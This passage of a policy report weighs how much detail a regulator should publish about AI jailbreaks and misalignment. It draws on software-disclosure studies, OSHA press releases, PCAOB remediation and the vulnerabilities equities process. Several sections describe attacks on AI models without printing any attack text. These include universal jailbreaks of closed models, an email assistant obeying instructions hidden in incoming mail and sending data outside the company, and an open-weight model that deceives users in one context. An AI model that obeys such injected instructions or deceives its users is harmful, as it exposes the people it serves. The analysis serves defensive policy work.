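In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day flaws, which attackers use before the public knows about them. Their data came from 11 million Windows computers and was collected by the security company Symantec. For each known flaw, they listed the malicious files that exploited it, then searched years of download records for the first appearance of any of those files. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

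The upper figure doesn't isolate the effect of publishing, so it is weaker evidence for secrecy than its size suggests. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, which are different measures from different sets of records. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. And 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 computers each before disclosure, so even a modest outbreak would produce a very large multiple.

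Another of their results, which is easier to apply, is that 42% of the flaws attacked only after disclosure were attacked within 30 days of it. This percentage excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so it shows how quickly interested attackers act, but not how likely attackers are to be interested.

Bilge and Dumitras also describe attackers hurrying because they expected a flaw to become public. In 2011, attackers who had used a flaw against the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed, apparently to get as much use from it as they could. A regulator that announces a publication date could cause a similar rush among people who already have the method.

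Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on software flaws that became public during the study period with attacks on flaws that stayed secret. They used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, where almost any attempt to connect is suspicious. They matched the traffic to 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003.

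In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between flaws and for changes over time, the increase fell to 0.11. Releasing a patch for an already public flaw was associated with 0.48 fewer attacks a day in the first analysis and 0.17 more in the second. Because the results depend so much on the method, an official can conclude that publication probably increases attacks somewhat, but shouldn't rely on either estimate of the increase.

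Two simpler findings don't depend on the choice of model. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws during the weeks of observation. The first attack came on average 16 days after publication if a patch was available, and 40 days if not. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from patches, because a patch shows which part of the program was wrong.

They also recorded whether working attack code or instructions were public, which comes closest to the official's question about detail. They found no clear effect, but because of how they set up the model, the estimate depended on a single flaw, so it is almost no evidence either way. Honeypots are also limited because they attract people who scan the internet for any weak machine. They reveal little about someone who has picked a particular company and is waiting for a way in.

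### Publishing early or late

A later study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws that their finders published immediately (full disclosure) with flaws that went first to vendors or security firms (limited disclosure). It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper for a university course.

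Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended earlier. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that full disclosure also led firms to install countermeasures sooner, after which attackers moved on to other flaws. They warn against reading the result as proof that limited disclosure is better. Their earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks in total under immediate disclosure.

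Equal numbers of attacks can cause unequal damage. An alert records an attempt, and an attempt in the first week, before most firms have protected themselves, is more likely to succeed than one six months later. The finders also chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Most importantly for a regulator, the flaws in both groups eventually became public, so the study provides no evidence about a jailbreak prompt that an agency never publishes.

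Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws were coming out at once. They suspect that attackers take advantage of busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention. A regulator can easily check whether its publication date coincides with a large release of software updates, and wait a few days if it does.

The main argument for publishing early is that it forces vendors to act. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study, which two of them co-wrote, that found vendors released patches sooner when a flaw became public early. But Bilge and Dumitras report that two groups using models inspired by game theory reached opposite conclusions about whether patches would immediately follow disclosure.

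A regulator that can order a repair needs the pressure that publication creates less than a lone researcher does. Before counting faster repair as a benefit of publishing the details, an official should ask whether a private demand with a deadline would have produced the same repair.

### How long the secret would have lasted

Withholding a method protects people only from attackers who would not have found it on their own. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same software flaw, and their results were quite different.

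Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that develops them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Other people found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the collection in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

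In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that 340 of the flaws, or 12.7%, had been rediscovered, meaning that at least two independent finders had reported them. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

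The researchers published these figures in October 2017 to correct their July version, which had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports. Some of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

Even the corrected figures probably miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and projects don't always record a second report. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL credits only one in its records.

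The studies' different results make sense because their flaws came from different sources. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, often while many others were searching the same popular products. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep and use, possibly with different search methods. Their count also leaves out anyone who found one of the same flaws and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that their data set is small and possibly unusual, and that how often such flaws become public is not quite critics' main concern.

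Neither percentage applies directly to jailbreaks. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can use any jailbreak that works, not just the one in the regulator's file. The many universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe came from simple, public techniques, so a capable attacker could probably have made one without the regulator's help. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggest that their overlap rate may be low because software flaws are so plentiful that there is usually another one to find. If so, removing a single flaw protects people only modestly. By the same reasoning, publishing one of many equivalent jailbreaks would add only modestly to the danger.

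That reasoning holds only where jailbreaks are plentiful. If testers spent weeks on a well-defended model and found only one, the file may describe an attack that few outsiders could find themselves.

### What AI has changed about speed

The exploit developers Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit. The Decoder reports that AI can turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The comparison is loose, because the developers started from flaws they had found themselves, whereas a patch shows where the flaw is. But the difference is still large enough to undermine any plan that assumes attackers need weeks.

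Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, and one reason it gives is that people can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches. Blocking this in one model has a limited effect, though, because even much smaller models could write the exploit code at issue in the June dispute.

Withholding technical details of a security flaw is less useful than it used to be. Once a vendor has released a patch, an attacker with a good model can learn from the patch most of what a regulator might leave out of its decision. Withholding the explanation for another month still makes the attack a little harder for people who wouldn't know how to analyse a patch. But it no longer gives customers a month to update safely, so warning them to update is more urgent than redacting the decision.

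AI models make short descriptions of a flaw more dangerous before a patch exists. If a regulator names the faulty component in a product, an attacker may be able to use a model to search that component for the flaw. Officials who consider "a flaw in the file-upload feature" too vague to help attackers should ask a tester how long a current model takes to find the flaw from that description.

AI makes exploits faster and easier to write, but attackers may still not use every flaw. In 2003 the honeypots recorded no attacks on 284 of the 328 flaws, and a lack of exploits is only one possible reason. Many flaws are in products that hardly anyone uses, or give an attacker nothing worth having, and AI does not make those targets more valuable.

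### Why a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

The software studies suggest that publication helps defenders as well as attackers, because many readers can protect themselves. Thousands of firms can install a patch, block some traffic or turn off a feature. If a jailbreak works on a closed model, only the developer can fix the model, and the regulator can tell the developer privately. Customers may want to know that the safeguard failed, but very few could do anything useful with the prompt. An attacker can use it immediately, without writing code. On this argument, detailed disclosure favours defenders less for jailbreaks than for software.

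A developer can repair a closed model for all its users at once, whereas users of ordinary software can take months or years to install a patch. Bilge and Dumitras found that 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws they studied were still detecting attacks when they finished their study, in some cases more than three years after disclosure. If the regulator waits until a closed model has been repaired before publishing the prompt, and the repair works, attackers can't use the prompt against that model.

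Sources disagree about how often such repairs work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme partly for that reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Neither side offers figures, and outsiders cannot easily check because developers do not routinely publish how long repairs take or how long they remain effective.

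Which details are dangerous also depends on how well the developer has repaired the weakness. If the developer has blocked one wording but left the underlying weakness in place, the original prompt no longer works, so publishing it mostly helps people who can rewrite it. An explanation of why the prompt worked could help them more, because they would know what to keep in the new version. An official who deletes the prompt but leaves in a clear explanation may therefore have removed the less useful part. Before any repair, the prompt is more useful than the explanation to readers with no skill, because they can copy a prompt but can't do much with a principle.

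There is little public data on how often a jailbreak for one model works on another, so the regulator will have to test each jailbreak it finds on other models. If the same prompt works on a rival's equally capable model, the accused company's fix hardly matters to an attacker, who can switch products.

Some of the people who would use a published method are dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. They also write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Jailbreaking is presumably hard enough to be worth teaching, and a tested prompt in an official document would save such groups some of that work.

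The comparison is different for an open-weight model because more readers can defend themselves. A business that runs its own copy can test it, replace it or stop using it for sensitive work. In that respect, exploitable misalignment in an open-weight model resembles an ordinary software flaw that takes a very long time to patch.

### A rough estimate of the added harm

A short formula can help an official to see which facts matter most:

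Added harm = *N*(1 − *r*)*uh*

Here *N* is the number of readers who would try the method, *r* is the share of them who would have had it anyway, *u* is the share of attempts that still work after any repair, and *h* is the average harm a successful attacker does.

As a made-up example, suppose 200 readers would each try a published jailbreak once, and 30% of them would have obtained it without the regulator. Publication then gives the jailbreak to 140 people who would not otherwise have had it. Let *h* be the average harm from one successful attempt. If nobody has fixed the model and the method always works, the added harm is 140*h*. If a fix blocks 99% of attempts, the added harm is 1.4*h*.

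The second result understates the added harm if people keep trying. If each person makes 100 independent attempts, 63% succeed at least once. Replacing *u* with that share brings the added harm back to about 89*h*. The table shows how much the result changes under different assumptions.

| Invented situation | *N* | *r* | *u* | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt published, no repair | 200 | 0.3 | 1 | 140*h* |
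| Repair blocks 99%, one attempt each | 200 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.4*h* |
| Same repair, 10 attempts each | 200 | 0.3 | 0.096 | 13*h* |
| Same repair, 100 attempts each | 200 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 89*h* |
| No repair, but the prompt already circulates widely | 200 | 0.9 | 1 | 20*h* |
| No repair, general description only | 20 | 0.7 | 1 | 6*h* |

The last row assumes that only 20 readers have the skill to rebuild the jailbreak from a general description, and that most people with that skill would have found a way to jailbreak the model anyway. On those numbers, publishing the description adds 6*h*, and publishing the prompt as well adds another 134*h*. A regulator deciding whether to publish the prompt would weigh that 134*h* against whatever the prompt would contribute to the public record.

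Rewording has a similar effect to repeated attempts. If a fifth of the 140 people rewrite the prompt and half of those succeed, the rewriters account for 14*h*. The other 112 people, using the published text once each against the 99% filter, account for about 1.1*h*. A test of the repair that used only the original wording would have missed more than nine-tenths of the harm.

The formula ignores people who already have the jailbreak and would lose access to it if the regulator published. In the example, 60 of the 200 already had it. If only publication could make the developer act, and the 99% repair was ready on the day of publication, those 60 people would lose most of their access. Assuming one attempt each, publication would prevent about 59*h* of harm and add 1.4*h*. This is unlikely if the regulator can order the repair in private, but it could happen if the regulator lacks that power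 or a foreign developer ignores its orders.

### Which of the numbers a regulator can find out

Of the four terms, *u* is the easiest to measure. Testers can try the method and reworded versions of it on the repaired model, making as many attempts as the developer's account limits allow. They should report both the share of simulated attackers who eventually succeed and the share of single attempts that succeed. They can repeat the test on rival models and use the highest result among those with similar capabilities, since an attacker can choose the most vulnerable one.

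An official can estimate *r* roughly by finding out what is already public. Staff can search social media and other places where jailbreakers publish their work, and ask trusted researchers whether they know the method. The developer of a closed model may be able to search its logs for similar prompts from unconnected accounts. A few matches would show that others had the method, but finding none would prove little, because attackers could be using another model or wording that the search missed.

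Nobody can observe *N* before publication. Page views are a poor substitute because most readers of an enforcement decision are lawyers, journalists or competitors. After publication, the developer could count the accounts that submit the published text or close variants of it. Some would belong to curious people and researchers, so the count would be an upper estimate for that model. If regulators asked for this count each time, they would gradually build up evidence on jailbreaks comparable to the evidence the honeypots provided on software.

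The last term, *h*, depends on expert judgement. It should include only the harm beyond what the attacker could have done with other tools, which is the idea behind capability gain in the CJS scale. If a weaker public model gives the same help freely, *h* is close to zero and the other terms hardly matter. An average can also mislead, because most of the 200 readers might do no damage while one uses the method to make a chemical weapon. A result of 1.4*h* might be tolerable for a jailbreak that helps with petty fraud but could be far too high for one that helps with chemical weapons.

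Officials shouldn't put much trust in a total, because *N* and *h* are so uncertain, but comparisons are safer. If the audience and the harm per attacker stay the same, waiting for a repair that cuts *u* from 1 to 0.01 reduces the added harm a hundredfold, whether 20 people or 2,000 would try the method.

In Case A, the universal jailbreak in a closed model, the comparison depends on *u*. The regulator can measure how well the repair resists persistent attackers and whether the prompts work on other models. If a rival's model is still vulnerable, publication could add nearly as much harm as if no repair had been made, however well the accused company has repaired its own model.

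In Case B, many people know that an assistant may obey instructions hidden in an email, but an attacker might not know that this product does. Most of the danger therefore comes from naming the product while it still leaks, though its customers need that information too. Once the firm has removed the assistant's permission to send data outside the company, *u* for that route falls to zero, and the wording of the attacker's email matters very little.

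For Case C, the deceptive open-weight model, *u* depends on what share of copies still run the old version. If 60% do, and the deception always works on them, the invented audience would add 84*h* of harm. Naming the context would lower that percentage over time, because businesses could test their copies and replace the ones that fail. The evaluators could ask the main download sites how many people have downloaded the corrected version, but a download does not show that anyone has stopped using the old one.

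## What publicity does for compliance and for learning

After estimating how much harm publishing a detail would add, an official still needs to know what it would achieve. Publicity may push the accused company and its competitors to take more care and teach others how to avoid the same failure. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in AI enforcement. The best evidence is about factories, water utilities and auditors, and it suggests that most of the benefit comes from facts of little use to attackers.

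### Naming unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects US workplaces but can visit only a small share of them. In 2009 it began routinely sending press releases about the worst offenders to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA usually issued a release when a fine was at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, but it did not tell employers about these thresholds.

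The thresholds allow a fair comparison. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, took workplaces with fines just above and just below the thresholds and compared what inspectors later found at their neighbours in the same industry.

Neighbours within 5 kilometres of a workplace just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years than neighbours of one just below it. OSHA did not apply its rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson divided 0.40 by 0.24 to estimate the effect of one release, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 just below the threshold.

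The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 fewer violations to a drop larger than the original 2.3. In a 2017 draft, Johnson repeated the calculation with invented thresholds and found no effect. Workplaces in other industries did not improve, however close they were.

The study's best-known figure is that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Johnson explained the calculation in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles and found 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 0.30 and dividing by 0.48 gives 194, and rounding probably explains the difference from 210.

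The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, because it counted only about 20 inspections within 5 kilometres. Most of the increase to 210 therefore came from counting more neighbours. The comparison also leaves out any effect that an ordinary inspection has on neighbours, and OSHA can't issue a release without inspecting someone first. A regulator shouldn't conclude that one announcement could replace 210 investigations.

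Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told Safety+Health that he doubted the effect would last. Johnson's results show no sign of it fading. Neighbours had 0.42 fewer violations per inspection in the first six months after a fine above the threshold and 0.50 fewer in the third year, though both estimates are imprecise. It is harder to answer Foulke's other complaint, that a company with 100 minor violations and a small total fine would never have appeared in a release, even if it had the worse safety problem.

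There is less evidence that publicity reformed the offenders themselves. Their violations fell by 1.4 at later inspections, from an average of 2.5. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the fall was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

### The name, the breach or the technical detail

In a fairly detailed release in April 2009, OSHA announced $73,275 in fines against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. The agency said the plant lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords where it should have had fixed wiring. Other plants could have used the release as a checklist.

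Johnson tested whether employers learned from the details in a release about a neighbour's violations. If they did, they should mainly have corrected the faults that the release described. Violations of the rules cited in the publicised case fell by 0.22 per inspection, from an average of 0.87, but violations of all other rules fell by the same amount, from an average of 1.45. About half of the improvement therefore concerned rules that the neighbour had not been caught breaking. The cited violations fell by a larger percentage, so the details may have helped a little.

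Every release combined a name, a breach and a penalty, so the effect of each alone is unknown. Fear of exposure explains the pattern better than technical instruction does. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about appearing in a release than about the fine. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

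After an employer's violations were publicised, neighbours within 10 kilometres had 0.46 fewer violations per inspection in areas with strong unions, but the change was almost exactly zero in areas with weak unions. The most likely explanation, given in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity helps workers make demands if they already have some bargaining power.

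The AI equivalent of a strong union might be a bank that can move its contract to another developer, or an insurer that can raise its price. People who use a free chatbot have much less influence. Regulators should therefore use enforcement notices to tell business customers which product failed, which promise the developer broke and how serious the failure was. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) reported that OSHA stopped issuing releases after 16 January 2025, but the agency has since resumed. In an August 2026 headline, OSHA announced that a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer had wilfully exposed workers to silica and faced $496,000 in proposed fines (*News Releases*, 2026). A regulator could describe a jailbroken model just as briefly.

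### When companies improve the numbers

Publicity also seems to have improved compliance among water utilities. Since the late 1990s, US law has required them to send customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Among larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, the policy reduced violations by 30% to 44% and more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Most of those customers could not switch supplier, so the pressure must have come from complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment.

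Utilities, however, collect the water samples themselves. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead studied a rule that let Massachusetts utilities avoid a bacteria violation by taking more samples than the law required, since extra clean samples lowered the share of bad ones. The utilities with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them. This may explain some of the drop in recorded violations.

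Surgeons have reacted to publicity in a more harmful way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and by surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients in other states. They found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients ended up with worse health. The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but doctors know things about a patient that the adjustment misses.

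AI developers could easily do something similar. If a regulator publishes the percentage of attacks that succeed, a developer can add thousands of weak attacks to its test and report a lower percentage. The developer could also skip areas where it expects to fail. OSHA's figures were harder to manipulate because the agency's own inspectors counted the violations. A regulator that wants to deter should publish results from its own testers where it can, along with the number of attempts and who chose them.

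### Secrecy for firms that fix the problem

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US public companies, uses the threat of publicity differently. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, those criticisms stay private permanently if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

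PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes the steps. The largest firms send a preliminary plan within 60 days of the report. The firm submits evidence of its changes by the end of the 12 months, and the board's staff then recommend whether to accept it. If the board rejects it, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for a review. Unless the commission overturns the decision, the board publishes the original criticism. The board still uses this power, and released withheld parts of two earlier reports on 1 September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026).

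A firm can satisfy the board before its repair is finished if it has acted in good faith and made reasonable progress. But promises alone are not enough, according to PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper on 34 firms. One firm offered training that only two of its seven relevant partners attended. Others wrote checklists covering only the audit areas that inspectors had criticised, or repeated a course that had already failed to solve the problem. An AI developer that blocks one wording of a jailbreak but leaves the weakness in place has made a similar repair.

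There is some evidence that audit firms respond. *No news is bad news* found that, from 2007 to 2015, firms that the PCAOB inspects every year charged lower fees once the 12 months had passed, but their clients' financial reporting improved. In separate research described in Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, Daniel Aobdia found that after the PCAOB criticised an audit, the firm spent more time on that client and did better work. Neither result shows that the promise of secrecy caused the improvement, because the rule covers every firm and there is no similar group without it to compare them with.

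The number of published faults can also fall for reasons unrelated to quality. Inspectors reported far fewer deficient audits at the four largest audit firms in 2025 than in 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but its analysis can't distinguish better auditing from more lenient inspections.

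The main objection to conditional secrecy is that it withholds information from investors, who rely on audits. Aobdia's *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies* finds that firms with more quality-control deficiencies tend to do worse audits. Some criticisms came out one to four years late, so the delay can be much longer than a year. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich's *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* concludes that the companies that hire the auditors already knew the contents before publication, which may leave them better informed than outsiders.

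An AI regulator could apply this rule to weaknesses in how a developer works, such as having too small a safety team or repeatedly ignoring reports from outside testers. It could promise to leave a criticism out of its public decision if the developer provides evidence by a set deadline that it has fixed the weakness. The rule would be wrong for Case B, the leaking email assistant, because customers need to switch the product off now. For internal weaknesses, the regulator could still publish how many criticisms it is withholding and the date each will become public if the developer does nothing.

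### What other people can learn

Deterrence can work on readers who understand nothing about the failure. Learning requires more explanation, and different readers need different things from it.

Engineers at other companies want to know which safeguard failed, why testing missed the problem, and which repairs failed. Customers need to know which product, versions and dates are affected, and what to do. To set prices, insurers need figures they can compare across companies rather than a vivid account of one incident. These figures include how often a kind of failure occurs, how long repairs take and what the losses were.

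Researchers have the best claim to the dangerous material, because they need the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and often the prompts themselves to check a regulator's result. But the regulator can share the prompts with a few dozen researchers under a confidentiality agreement without publishing them.

Two reports by the US Cyber Safety Review Board show how much a government can explain to the first of these groups without teaching anyone to attack. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021 to study major cyber incidents. Its members were government officials and industry experts. It could not impose fines and relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

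Its first report, in July 2022, covered Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j logging software. The board traced the flaw to a feature that the project had accepted in 2013, and said that the volunteers who maintained the software lacked the resources for a proper security review. It described how an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported the flaw and how news of it got out before the fix was ready. Many organisations then struggled to find where they were using Log4j, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

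A reader can learn to keep a list of software components and to pay for security reviews of free software without seeing any attack code. The report isn't a perfect test, though, because working attacks had been public for seven months and the board had few secrets left to protect.

The board's report on Microsoft, released in April 2024, is closer to an enforcement decision. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, with login credentials forged using a stolen Microsoft signing key. The board explained that the key dated from 2016 and should no longer have worked. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage in 2021 and had no system to flag old ones. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open business accounts too. The State Department discovered the intrusion partly because it had paid extra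 for detailed logs.

The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also criticised the company for leaving a mistaken public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months. The following month Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security, although it had begun a wider security programme before the report. The report named the company, its decisions and the dates, but anyone repeating the attack would still have needed a valid key, and Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained theirs.

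Regulators have less room for this kind of explanation with jailbreaks, because describing the cause may come close to describing the method. They can safely publish "The developer ignored three warnings from its own testers." But "The developer never tested its filter on requests of this type" tells attackers what to try, even though it sounds like a similar remark about management. A tester should therefore read the account of the failed process as well as the technical section.

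The board had not examined an AI incident by January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members. At the time, they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Regulators can still publish lessons of their own. As part of a review of its inspections, the PCAOB is considering public reports that link inspection results to root causes and common themes. An AI regulator with several cases could publish similar reports, and grouping the cases would make it harder to trace a weakness to a particular product.

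### How publicity can discourage testing and reporting

The case against publicity is that it can discourage companies from looking for vulnerabilities. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests on its model and finds 50 jailbreaks, while another runs 100 tests and finds one. If a regulator publishes the totals, the more careful developer looks 50 times worse. Its managers may respond by testing less, discussing results by phone or keeping the worst ones out of written reports. The public and the engineers who could have fixed the model then know less than before.

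Lawsuits increase the temptation, since written findings can become evidence of negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives a company a reason not even to acknowledge a jailbreak report from outside. They say developers take liability seriously, and cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in support of a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism.

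Aviation faced this problem in 1974. On 1 December a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of it some other way, as long as it was inadvertent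 and the pilot's first in five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so the protection evidently encourages people to come forward. That total doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented. The system would also be difficult to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots might make the same mistake, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a reader may recognise one of them from a single technical detail. Pilots also have a stronger motive to report, since they are on board the aircraft. Anonymous reports would leave out the company's name, and naming companies is probably what made OSHA's releases work. California's anonymised summaries of AI incidents have the same drawback.

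A regulator can keep much of the benefit of publicity by separating near-miss reports from enforcement cases. It could let developers and their employees report near misses to a body with no power to punish, and publish those reports without names. It would name companies only in enforcement cases, and mainly for failing to act, such as leaving a known jailbreak open for six months. This gives other developers a reason to make repairs, whereas criticising a company for having found a jailbreak would give them a reason to stop looking.

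The law already addresses part of the worry about lawsuits. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective, though this rule doesn't clearly protect the test report that led to the repair. Aviation has stronger protection. Plaintiffs suing for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which contain its conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. A regulator can't give AI findings that kind of protection without legislation.

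Avoiding tests doesn't protect a company from lawsuits, because a plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have run them. In the United States, the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a developer that stops testing loses the evidence it needs to tell customers that its model resists misuse. These risks are greatest for large developers that advertise their safety. A small company that makes no such claims can still gain by not testing.

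### Which details each benefit depends on

In Case A, the universal jailbreak in a closed model, the regulator wants to deter false advertising. Other developers will respond to the company's name, the promise it made, the share of attempts in which testers got past the safeguards, and the penalty. Nothing in the OSHA evidence suggests that publishing the jailbreak prompts as well would make them more careful. The regulator also has a reason to rely publicly on its own testers' results where it can, because other companies may stop writing internal reports if the developer's report becomes the main evidence in the complaint.

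Other firms can learn more from Case B. Those that sell email assistants need to know that the assistant in this case followed instructions in incoming mail and had permission to send data outside the company. That is enough for them to check their own products' permissions. Customers need to know the product's name, and publishing it also provides the deterrent.

Case C, the open-weight model that deceives its users in a certain context, is the exception because publishing only the safe facts wouldn't protect businesses that hold copies. They need the context itself, or a test that may reveal it. Publishing the developer's name and a general description might still deter others from releasing a model without enough testing.

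## Who decides: lessons from the vulnerabilities equities process

Even with good estimates of harm and benefit, someone has to weigh one against the other. The people closest to a case shouldn't do this alone, because the accused company wants less published and the lawyers who built the case want their best proof included. Intelligence agencies face a sharper version of this conflict when they find a flaw in popular software. They can tell the vendor, which protects all the software's users, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The US government makes this choice through the **vulnerabilities equities process** (VEP), in which agencies with different interests, or "equities", decide together.

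### How the American process works

The process began in 2010 as an internal NSA mechanism for discussing zero-day flaws with other agencies, according to Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch*. The EFF, a digital rights group, sued for the policy under the Freedom of Information Act in 2014. The Trump administration published a charter on 15 November 2017, The Washington Times (2017) reported. By then the government faced growing criticism for hoarding flaws, and it had lost control of classified hacking tools that others used in large attacks.

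Under the charter, agencies submit flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once its vendor knows about it. The agency that found the flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret, and submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to respond. If they disagree with the recommendation, the agencies' experts have seven more business days to settle the matter before it goes to the Equities Review Board.

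The board meets monthly, or sooner if necessary. Its members come from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and seven departments: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. After a decision to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has decided to keep secret.

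Peter Swire, a law professor who helped design the process, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities* that the process had to include agencies outside intelligence, partly because its decisions affect trade. He named Commerce, State and the US Trade Representative. The 2017 board includes Commerce and State, but not the Trade Representative or any consumer protection agency.

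The members weigh four groups of considerations. On defence, they ask how widely people use the product, how hard the flaw is to exploit, whether others are likely to find it, and whether users would install a patch. On intelligence and law enforcement, they ask what the flaw would let the government do and whether it has another way to do it. On commercial relations, they ask whether the government's relations with companies would suffer if the companies learned it had known about the flaw. On international relations, they consider the same risk with foreign governments.

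The charter favours disclosure unless the government has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Short of full disclosure, the board can circulate advice on protecting systems without describing the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, or warn allied governments in secret.

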